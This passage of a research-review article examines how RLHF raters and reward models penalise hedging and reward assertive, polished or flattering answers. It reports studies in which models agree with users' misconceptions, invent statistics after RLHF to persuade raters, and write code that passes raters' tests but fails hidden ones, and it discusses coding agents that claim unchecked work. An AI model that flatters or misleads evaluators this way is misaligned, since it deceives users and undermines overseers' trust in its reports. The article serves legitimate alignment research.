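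The figures also pool all four datasets, so they can't show whether Anthropic's raters, who had read that lying isn't helpful, rejected hedged texts less often than the others did. Nor do they separate warranted hedges from needless ones, which matters because hedged answers are often wrong. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, using 49 different prompts. Answers with hedges were correct 32% of the time and answers with expressions of certainty 53% of the time, while random guessing would score 25%. If the preference datasets follow a similar pattern, raters who cared only about correctness would reject hedged texts more often than plain ones, even if they didn't dislike hedging. A rater who values candor should sometimes prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one, but the pooled counts can't show whether raters did.

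Zhou and colleagues also compared models from before and after training on human feedback. Answers from OpenAI's earlier models, davinci and text-davinci-002, expressed doubt more often than certainty, while answers from text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, expressed certainty more often. This may be compatible with the suspicion that OpenAI's instruction about humility produced too many hedges, because the two observations concern different models and different behavior. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases of doubt and certainty in answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas the problem with the cannonball reply is that it doesn't commit to an obvious answer. A reward model could penalize "I'm not sure" and still reward a long list of considerations.

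### What users lose when hedges disappear

Even a small bias in the labels matters if people rely on hedges to decide when to trust a model. In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do, using a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Participants saw a question and only the start of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", without the answer itself. They then decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

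The 25 participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time both when he expressed certainty and when he stated an answer plainly. When he hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Plain answers therefore sound certain to users, so a model that stops hedging appears certain of all its answers.

Three further groups of 25 saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer scored zero. The researchers dropped the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, so the scores probably overstate how well the average participant did.

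When Marvin sounded certain only if he was right and hedged only if he was wrong, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time. In the overconfident version, he gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants scored 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when his confidence matched his accuracy again. They also began trusting his hedged answers, all of which were wrong, 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the first experiment. In the underconfident version, Marvin hedged five correct answers. Participants scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%.

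This result matters for how a developer should weigh the two errors an honesty-first instruction might cause, needless hedging and overconfidence. Needless hedging hurt users more at first, but they adapted once the model stopped overhedging, whereas early overconfidence did lasting damage. The study is small, covers one easy-to-score kind of question, and includes only participants from the United States. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty, which is close to an honesty-first instruction, but they did not test this remedy.

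### Agreement with the user

The labels may depart from the guideline in ways other than hedging. Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that crowdworkers tended to choose truthful responses, other things being equal, but also responses that matched the user's beliefs and preferences. Matching the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of a choice, though not always the strongest. Crowdworkers who had read that lying isn't helpful could therefore reward both truthfulness and flattery in the same dataset.

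Hedging is sometimes warranted, and so is agreement when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamines Anthropic's data and two other collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Chosen responses were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. The size and direction of the difference also depended on the topic, the user's openness and how each project collected its labels. So some of the apparent flattery in the pooled data is raters approving of correct answers. Sorting hedges by whether the answer was wrong would test Zhou and colleagues' result in a similar way.

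Sharma and colleagues also tested unwarranted agreement. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one that corrected the user and explained why and one that convincingly agreed. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. None of them held the misconception as the imagined user did, so flattery can't explain their errors. On hard questions, they often couldn't tell which reply was true.

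### Reward models still penalize hedges

Anthropic's reward model learned from raters who had read the line about lying. Bai and colleagues tested it on comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored the better response higher in 86% of them, while another research team had reported an average of 75% for people. But in its three most confident mistakes, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading.

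In the worst case, a user asks for help understanding the US presidential election. One reply apologizes for not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other describes the Electoral College at length but gives the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward model strongly favored the second reply. Bai and colleagues note that researchers wrote that reply by hand, so it was unlike the model-written responses in the training data. The comparison is also harsh, because the honest reply is nearly useless for such a common question. A reply that explained the basics and admitted doubt about the numbers would have been a fairer test of whether the reward model valued candor.

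Zhou and colleagues found a much larger penalty for hedging in an open-source reward model trained on the four datasets they had searched. They used the model to score short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. If differences between scores work like log odds, as in the training loss, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that raters would choose the plain one more than 99 times in 100. The actual labels favored plain replies by a few percentage points. Some of this difference must come from the test, since the replies contained only an opening phrase and no answer, which raters would not normally see. Still, a mild preference in the labels may become a strong one in the reward model, whose scores are used to train the language model.

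Newer reward models also penalize hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the then leader of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and the older open-source model that Zhou and colleagues had scored. For each question they added the same hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...", to correct and incorrect answers. They argue that a good reward model $r$ should order the four versions as follows:

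$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged}) \ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

The right-hand inequality rewards warranted hedges, since doubt about a wrong answer helps the user, and the left-hand one discourages needless hedges. The test therefore separates the two kinds of hedge, which the pooled counts do not, but it applies to reward models and not to raters.

All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one significantly more often than not, even though the hedge was warranted. When Fein and colleagues added the hedge to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. These tests used one fixed phrase and questions with clear answers, and the scores can't be traced to any particular guideline. A reward model might score hedged answers lower because raters disliked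 hedges, or because hedged answers in its training data were usually worse in other ways.

Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty without collecting new labels. A reward model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers took the average list for hedged answers, subtracted the average list for direct ones, and scaled the result to get a direction $p$ that stands for hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every new text before the model scored it:

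$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

After this change, the models generally scored hedged answers higher more often. But when a model could already identify the correct answer without any hedges, it now scored direct answers higher, and when it had picked the wrong one, it scored hedged answers higher. This looks more like improved sensitivity to correctness than a blanket shift toward hedging. It also suggests that the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but the penalty on hedging was masking it.

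Earlier reward models favored long answers, so developers curated the training data to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues also found that several newer models penalize length, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. An honesty-first instruction that teaches raters to stop marking down hedged answers could overcorrect in the same way.

Of these studies, the one closest to a controlled test of an honesty instruction also uses a reward model. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model, and compared its choices with and without a short exchange placed before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The reward model, prompts and candidate replies were the same, so the added exchange accounts for the difference in its choices.

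For each of the 266 misconceptions, they generated 4,096 replies from a model instructed to agree with the user and let the reward model pick the best. With the request for truthfulness, it picked fewer replies that went along with the misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model without the request picked a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred a truthful reply would still have picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the available replies was truthful. Adding the request closed only a small part of the overall gap to the ideal scorer.

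## Why assertive and polished answers still win when raters look for errors

Raters who follow an honesty-first instruction still have to judge for themselves which answer is more accurate, and an answer's tone and length can mislead them. Even a rater who fully accepts that accuracy comes first may therefore choose the wrong answer because it sounds more accurate.

Several research teams have asked people to look for errors in model answers and then compared their verdicts with a more reliable check. This evidence is indirect, because none of the teams compared raters with and without an honesty-first instruction. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closest. Two separate groups scored the same answers, and only one checked them for errors first.

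### Scoring answers after a list of error checks

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 answers to three kinds of request: summarize a news article, write a product description from an Amazon listing, and explain how to do something. Four language models wrote most of the answers, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. Crowdworkers saw two answers at a time.

One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, based on "whatever criteria you think are important." They were asked to imagine that they had sent the request and to consider how happy they would be with the answer. The other group first marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent, including factual errors, misstatements of the material in the request (which the researchers call inconsistency), repetition, and refusals of reasonable requests. They were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google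 and to judge each kind of error separately. They then gave an overall score, again as if they were the user. Neither group was told that accuracy should outweigh everything else.

The checkers' overall scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that looking for particular errors made them matter more in the final score. Priming probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison is biased toward finding it because the same people marked the errors and gave the primed scores. A checker who disliked an answer could mark more errors in it and also score it lower, while the other group's scores were compared with other people's error marks.

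The average scores hardly moved. The largest change for any of the five sources was 0.13 points, for the model Falcon 40B, which scored 3.79 without the checks and 3.66 with them. This dropped it from first place to second, behind MPT 30B. The checkers had marked more errors of most kinds in Falcon's answers than in MPT's, but fewer factual errors (4.17% of answers against 5.56%), so the new order put the model with more marked factual errors first. In a second experiment with a slightly different set of models, the checkers gave all five models higher scores than the other group did, by 0.02 to 0.11 points, so checking for errors did not make people harsher in general.

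Averages are a poor way to detect this kind of effect, though. The checkers marked factual errors in fewer than 9% of any source's answers. If each marked answer had lost half a point, a source with errors in 8% of its answers would have lost only 0.04 points on average, even though those answers would have become much less likely to win a comparison. An experiment on preference labels would need to count how often raters choose each answer in pairs where only one contains an error.

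Hosking and colleagues also paid £0.60 per pair for checking errors but £0.30 for overall scores, since checking takes longer. The checkers therefore spent more effort on each answer, and may have looked facts up, before they scored it. Any change in their scores reflects these differences as well as the wording of the instruction.

### Raters missed more errors in assertive answers

The second experiment tested whether tone affects the error checks. Hosking and colleagues added one of four instructions, hidden from the crowdworkers, to some of the prompts. One told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way," as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Another told it to respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if it were very knowledgeable. The other two asked for simple and complex language. The models wrote 1,500 answers in total.

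Separate groups of crowdworkers gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The tone might also have changed the actual number of errors in the answers, so the three researchers checked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found two kinds of error.

| Hidden instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
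|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, while the researchers found the opposite. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, about 23% of the assertive answers they judged factually correct contained an error by the researchers' count, compared with about 6% of the cautious ones. If some of the marks were false alarms, both figures would be higher.

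These crowdworkers were told to look facts up, and most of them were paying attention. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal answer with one the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time.

Raters also marked answers as factually wrong more often when they were attached to the wrong request, although this does not make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences how they judge each kind of error. This could also explain the result for tone. If an assertive answer makes a good first impression, raters may look less hard for mistakes in it. The researchers think that precise instructions, several worked examples and training for knowledgeable raters could reduce the problem, but they did not test these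 remedies.

The researchers who designed the experiment also served as its experts, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Their sample was also small. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five versions of the prompt, each version had about 60, so the 24.6% represents about 14 answers and the 12.5% about six. The difference between those two rates could be chance. The finding that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive answers is better supported.

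The figures also exclude refusals, whose share rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Hosking and colleagues left them out because raters find a refusal's errors hard to interpret, and they report that including them does not significantly change the conclusions. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which probably explains part of their lower error rate. A developer might not want to reward a model for avoiding errors by saying little.

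### Giving accuracy more weight can backfire

An instruction can increase the weight that raters put on accuracy while leaving them just as likely to misjudge which answer is accurate. The choice model used earlier to separate candor from assertiveness can show the consequences. Suppose raters respond to how accurate an answer appears, and that its tone affects this appearance. For two answers that differ in accuracy and assertiveness, the log odds of choosing the first are then

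$$w_f\,(\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{assertiveness}}) + w_a\,\Delta_{\text{assertiveness}}$$

where $w_f$ is the weight on apparent accuracy, $w_a$ is the direct appeal of an assertive tone, and $\lambda$ measures how much that tone raises an answer's apparent accuracy. Collecting the terms gives a total weight on assertiveness of $w_a + \lambda w_f$. An accuracy-first instruction that raises $w_f$ therefore also raises the total weight on assertiveness, unless $\lambda$ is zero.

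In the login example, suppose the candid report has one unit more accuracy and one unit less assertiveness than the clean one. The candid report's log odds of winning are then $w_f(1-\lambda) - w_a$. The table uses invented values, in which $w_a$ stays at 0.6 and the instruction raises $w_f$ from 0.2 to 1.

| How much tone affects apparent accuracy | Candid report chosen before the instruction | Candid report chosen after it |
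|---|---|---|
| Slightly ($\lambda$ = 0.25) | 39% | 54% |
| More than real accuracy does ($\lambda$ = 1.2) | 35% | 31% |

When tone only slightly affects apparent accuracy, the instruction works and most raters choose the candid report. When tone matters more than the facts, raters who try harder to choose the accurate report choose the false one more often. The dividing line is $\lambda = 1$. Hosking and colleagues' factual error rates fall on the side where the instruction backfires, since crowdworkers judged assertive answers more accurate than cautious ones, while the researchers found them less accurate. But those rates describe groups of answers to different requests, and raters may check more carefully when two reports contradict each other.

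Raters who can see the test log can judge accuracy from better evidence than tone, which would bring $\lambda$ closer to zero. Developers should therefore make errors easier to see before or while telling raters to care more about them. Researchers who find no instruction effect should also ask raters which answer they believed was more accurate. If raters chose the answer they thought was more accurate, the instruction changed their priorities but the task gave them too little information to judge accuracy.

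### Long wrong answers and short correct ones

Polish can also hide errors that take no special knowledge to notice. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. Some answers contained invented facts, some had spelling or grammatical mistakes, and some were about 50 words long instead of 100. For a question about effective ways to deal with stress, the answer with major factual errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day, watching Netflix for at least five hours, and practicing "Floga," a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

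On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared pairs of these answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. They could not submit a choice for the first 20 seconds. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the same pairs under the same instructions and spent about two minutes on each. The instructions did not tell either group to put accuracy first. Wu and Aji do not report what they paid.

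They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organizations use to rank players. In this version, each kind of answer starts near 1,000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result when the two meet, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

| Kind of answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from experts |
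|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes but correct, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The crowdworkers' ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would win about 58% of its comparisons with a short correct one. Experts would choose the short correct answer about 69% of the time. The crowdworkers also rated answers with grammatical mistakes slightly below answers with major factual errors, while experts rated the answers with grammatical mistakes far higher.

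Length still influenced the experts, whose ratings favor a long answer with one minor error over a short correct one about 65% of the time. This can be reasonable, since an extra 50 words of mostly good advice may outweigh one wrong number, especially for a rater who hasn't been told that accuracy comes first. An honesty-first guideline would have to specify whether a small error outweighs a large gain in useful detail. OpenAI tried to settle the same conflict in its evaluation guideline by making an exception for much more helpful answers.

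Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, with a definition of each on the screen. This is closer to an honesty-first instruction because one question covered only factual correctness and logical consistency. Experts were good but not perfect at finding the factual errors. Crowdworkers, however, gave short answers with several major errors almost the same accuracy rating as short correct ones (955 against 963), which implies that they would pick each about half the time when comparing the two for accuracy.

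Length also affected the accuracy ratings. Crowdworkers rated long correct answers 1056 for accuracy and short correct answers 963, even though neither contained factual errors. Experts rated them 1180 and 1040. Raters may have thought fuller answers were more accurate, or their view of an answer's helpfulness may have influenced all three judgments. Either way, asking about accuracy separately did not stop other qualities from affecting the accuracy ratings.

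These results apply to a particular kind of crowd work. Each worker judged at most 20 pairs, and the 20-second delay only set a minimum time. The questions came from a set of 40, so a few poorly chosen ones could affect the ratings. Comparing experts with crowdworkers also doesn't isolate the effect of education, because the experts may have been more motivated.

### Raters who earned more for being right

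In the studies by Hosking and colleagues and by Wu and Aji, raters could know that an answer was wrong and still prefer it for some other reason. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, removed that possibility by asking raters only whether a model's output was correct and paying them more for correct judgments. This made accuracy the only criterion, which differs from an instruction to put accuracy first because raters had nothing else to rank it against.

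In the reading task, 35 raters saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for any other. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. If they were completely confident, they earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. The difference was smaller for less confident verdicts.

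Wen and colleagues screened 45 readers and 20 programmers, and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model. The remaining raters judged outputs from two versions of each model, one from before RLHF and one from after, without knowing which was which.

Two versions of the reading task used different reward models. One model was trained on human judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. The table shows how often raters reached the wrong verdict overall and how often they approved a wrong output.

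| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters who judged the model trained with the task-specific reward model were wrong more often than the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two answers, even though they could see the passage and were offered a bonus for finding the right answer. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, yet raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often.

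The raters seemed to try at least as hard with the trained model. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training made the models better at appearing correct. When one was asked whether redirecting money toward open-access journals would improve publications or increase publishers' funds, it chose the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics about the economic benefits of open access. A rater approved the answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it. Before training, the model sometimes invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, which was easier to catch, or argued for one option and ended up defending the other. The trained model argued more consistently.

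The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the problem's full test set. The rater was completely confident the program was correct.

An accuracy-first instruction could do little about this, because these raters already had good reason to care about accuracy but lacked a reliable way to recognize it in the time available. Honesty-first instructions would face the same problem whenever a report contains invented evidence of success. A rater who wants to reward honesty may judge a report with invented test counts and file names to be more honest than one that admits a page was not checked.

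There are serious doubts, however, about why the trained models became so persuasive. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training process cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it.

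Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model, and made some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original run's pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy disappeared. When they went back to the cut passages but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but the pattern did not return, so it seems fragile. Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic setup for human evaluation, though their paper does not mention it.

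The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, and the size of the effect is probably not typical. It has less bearing on the raters' errors, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. In that study, raters saw the passage and still approved 65–70% of the trained models' wrong answers. A model that can't know the answer and learns only to argue well may be an unusually hard test for raters, but it is a useful one because coding agents also sometimes report on work they have not checked.

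### Confidence and reputation in newer studies

Two more recent studies looked at what people do with confident answers and how they rate a model after hearing that it is good. Neither collected preference labels or told people to put accuracy first, so both are indirect evidence.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had bilingual participants play Zhou and colleagues' trivia game in English and one other language (French, German or Japanese), with different questions in each. When the AI agent's reply opened with an expression of strong certainty, participants relied on it about 65% of the time on average. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese.

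Participants in the Japanese group were more willing to rely on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases such as "I think", so a hedge carries less information. The models hedged more in Japanese, in line with this custom, but participants discounted the hedges, so the extra caution did not protect them. A guideline that uses English examples to show raters what candid doubt looks like may therefore work quite differently in translation.

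Raters may not agree on how certain a phrase sounds. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort model phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. Raters told to choose the answer whose confidence matches its accuracy must judge both, and these figures suggest that confidence is hard to judge consistently.

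Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, studied the effect of a model's reputation. They had 162 people work with one of six models on three creative tasks, after reading a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. Both groups' ratings became more realistic after the tasks, but the gap did not fully close. Changes in people's ratings were predicted by whether the model had met their expectations and how much more confident they felt working with it, but not by the quality of the work they produced with it.

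The tasks included inventing humorous acronyms, which has no single correct answer, so expectations could easily influence the ratings. GPT-5 also scored the quality of the work, although people who checked a subset agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other. This bias is easier to deal with than assertiveness because a developer can hide the model's name from raters, as Wen et al. and Wu and Aji did, but can't hide an answer's tone.

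### Good ratings without an assertive tone

Answers that seemed more assertive tended to receive higher overall quality scores in the data Hosking and colleagues collected. The correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the complexity of the language. Answers written under the cautious instruction received the lowest scores.

The correlation alone can't show that assertiveness raised the scores. Raters might see a good answer as more assertive, as the researchers acknowledge. The wording of the question may also have strengthened the correlation. The group that rated assertiveness judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good.

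The cautious answers sometimes deserved their low scores, too. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. This hedge was needless because the model could provide a recipe, so a rater following an honesty-first guideline would have no reason to reward it. Cases like this one may also contribute to the small disadvantage of hedged texts in the pooled preference datasets.

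Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall scores given by raters who had not checked for errors. Refusals of reasonable requests lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. This fits with refusals taking less effort to spot. Checkers agreed closely on which answers were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on which contained factual errors (0.64). An error that raters don't notice can't lower a score, so the small effect of factual errors may reflect what raters noticed as much as what they valued.

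Command 52B is also the best evidence that an answer can be rated highly without sounding assertive. Across the hidden instructions, its answers tended to sound less assertive than other models' answers that received the same quality scores. Raters who had not checked for errors gave it an average overall score of 3.72, the highest of the five models in the second experiment. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, tended to sound more assertive than other models at the same quality.

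Hosking and colleagues take the difference as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than it raises quality. The models differ in size, training data and much else, so the comparison can't establish that. A replication would also be useful because two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command.

Command 52B's scores suggest that raters will accept a modest tone when the answer is useful, so an honesty-first guideline may not have to counter a preference for assertiveness in every comparison. The guideline's worked examples could show accurate, detailed answers without overstated claims next to polished answers with an error that raters can verify for themselves.

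## Experiments on the wording and placement of instructions

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to an honesty-first or a generic guideline and compared their preference labels, but researchers have run controlled experiments on how to word, teach and display other instructions. This evidence is indirect because the raters applied criteria such as points in a game or wheelchair access, but it suggests which kinds of instruction can change a rater's judgment.

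### Teaching raters a criterion

In the closest experiment, randomly chosen people learned a criterion for picking between two options. The experiment, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), used a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. In the paper's example, the vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, drove the vehicle themselves, and then chose between short stretches of two paths.

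One group learned to choose the path that collected more points within the stretch, and another learned to choose the path whose moves came closer to the best possible play. A control group learned only the game. The two criteria sometimes lead to different choices, because a vehicle that wanders collecting coins can be ahead for a while even though heading straight for the destination would earn more in the end.

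To measure how closely each group followed a criterion, the researchers used it to predict choices:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(k\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $s$ is how well a path does on the criterion, $k$ sets how strictly choices follow it, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward-model loss. They then averaged the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for each actual choice. A lower average means the labels fit the criterion better.

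Labels from both taught groups fit the group's criterion better than the control group's labels did (p < 0.01 for each). The taught groups had a lesson with a worked example and practice with feedback, but they also saw a different question on screen when choosing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the lesson and the question. Each group had only 10 people, who judged 50 pairs each, and the statistical test compared individual labels. If each rater's labels were as correlated as in the earlier sample-size example ($\rho = 0.05$), a group's 500 labels would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones.

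The lessons did not always carry over to a new game. In a follow-up, participants learned a criterion in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game with new scoring. Those who had learned to count points still followed their criterion more closely than the control group, but those who had learned to compare moves with the best play did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that a harder lesson followed by a new game tired the latter group, who did report more trouble concentrating and applying what they had learned.

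Judging honesty is probably more like judging the best play than counting points, because a rater has to work out what the agent should have reported. A rater who learns to spot invented flight prices may not notice that an agent never checked a password-reset page. It would be safer to take the practice examples from the kind of answers raters will judge.

Following a criterion also doesn't guarantee useful labels. When the researchers trained game-playing models on the labels, those from the group taught to compare moves with the best play led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's. Labels from the group taught to count points gave comparatively poor results, although that group had also followed its criterion.

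Raters' beliefs about how their labels will be used can also affect how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgment when they thought their answers would shape a learning system. An honesty-first guideline that mentions training could have this effect even if the rest of its wording had none, so a control group should be told the same thing about what the labels are for.

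### Rules, incomplete rules and standards

The clearest evidence on wording comes from *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024). The researchers recruited 307 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person sorted the same 100 photographs of building entrances by whether the entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair.

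The researchers borrowed a distinction from law. A rule fixes the deciding facts in advance, as in a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A standard leaves them to judgment, as in a ban on driving at excessive speed. The experiment had three versions of the instructions, assigned at random:

- The standard defined a barrier-free entrance as one that a wheelchair user can enter without another person's help.
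- The incomplete rules prohibited steps, allowed a small doorstep where technically necessary, and required ramps to be safe and easy to use.
- The full rules limited doorsteps to 2 centimeters, told annotators to ask whether the photograph showed a stair or a mere doorstep, and required ramps to have a handrail.

| Instructions | Photographs labeled correctly | Annotators who said the instructions "helped a lot" | Photographs that gave annotators trouble |
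|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 43% | 18 of 100 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | 40% | 16 of 100 |
| Full rules | 85.6% | 56% | 14 of 100 |

The full rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the standard, while the incomplete rules raised it by only two. Annotators with the incomplete rules took about as long as those with the full ones. They did much of the work of checking a rule but lacked the details needed to decide difficult cases.

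Many honesty guidelines resemble the standard or the incomplete rules. Anthropic's line that "lying isn't helpful" is a standard. *HonestLLM* (2024) gave human raters a guideline that looks more specific but is incomplete. Raters had to choose the assistant that better explained why it did not answer directly and gave better guidance, and then consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. The guideline does not cover cases where one assistant explains why it can't answer and the other answers correctly.

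For the coding agent's reports, a full rule might state that a report claiming a check missing from the log loses to a report without such a claim. It would also need to cover reports that omit a failed test without claiming success, because raters could reasonably disagree about whether the omission is dishonest.

The doorway experiment can also show whether the rules improved sensitivity or only made annotators more suspicious. Half of the entrances were barrier-free, and annotators correctly recognized from 86% of these (under the standard, with no bonus) to 95% (under the full rules, with a bonus for accuracy). They correctly identified 60% of entrances with barriers under the standard and 76% under the full rules. If a hit is a barrier-free entrance labeled barrier-free, these figures give a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1.3 under the standard and 2.4 under the full rules. The criterion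 $c$ hardly changes, from −0.41 to −0.47. These values are rough because the published percentages average over people and do not all cover the same groups. Still, the rules seem to have improved annotators' judgment without a general shift toward either label.

The researchers measured accuracy against labels that one of them had assigned using the full rules. Annotators who had the standard were therefore marked wrong if they sensibly decided that a wheelchair user could manage a ramp without a handrail. Laux and colleagues reply that annotators still made errors when they had the exact criteria, and that differing interpretations are undesirable for accessibility. An honesty experiment that scored raters against its own guideline would have the same limitation, because it would measure how well raters had learned the developer's definition of honesty, which users may not share.

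The researchers also offered half of the annotators a bonus. Everyone received £4.50, and the bonus group could earn another £3 if at least eight of ten randomly selected answers were correct. The bonus group was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the others, but the gain was statistically significant only under the full rules. With both the full rules and the bonus, accuracy reached 86.7%.

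Rules improved accuracy with less added time than the bonus, which also cost extra money. Annotators with the rules took 2.95 seconds per photograph, 15% longer than the standard, while the bonus raised the average from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds. Slower annotators were more accurate only under the full rules, perhaps because the others had no precise criterion to spend the time applying. Annotators set their own pace, so this association doesn't prove that more time would have made any of them more accurate.

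Laux and colleagues expect rules to work best when cases are frequent and alike, and standards to have advantages when cases vary or annotators have expertise. Rules probably suit coding-agent reports, since most make the same few claims about tests, files and finished work. Raters who judge medical advice, poems and travel plans in one session would need many rules or a standard that covers all three.

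### Warning raters about misleading features

A developer might instead warn raters that good writing can hide mistakes. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar warning on people trying to tell human writing from GPT-3 text.

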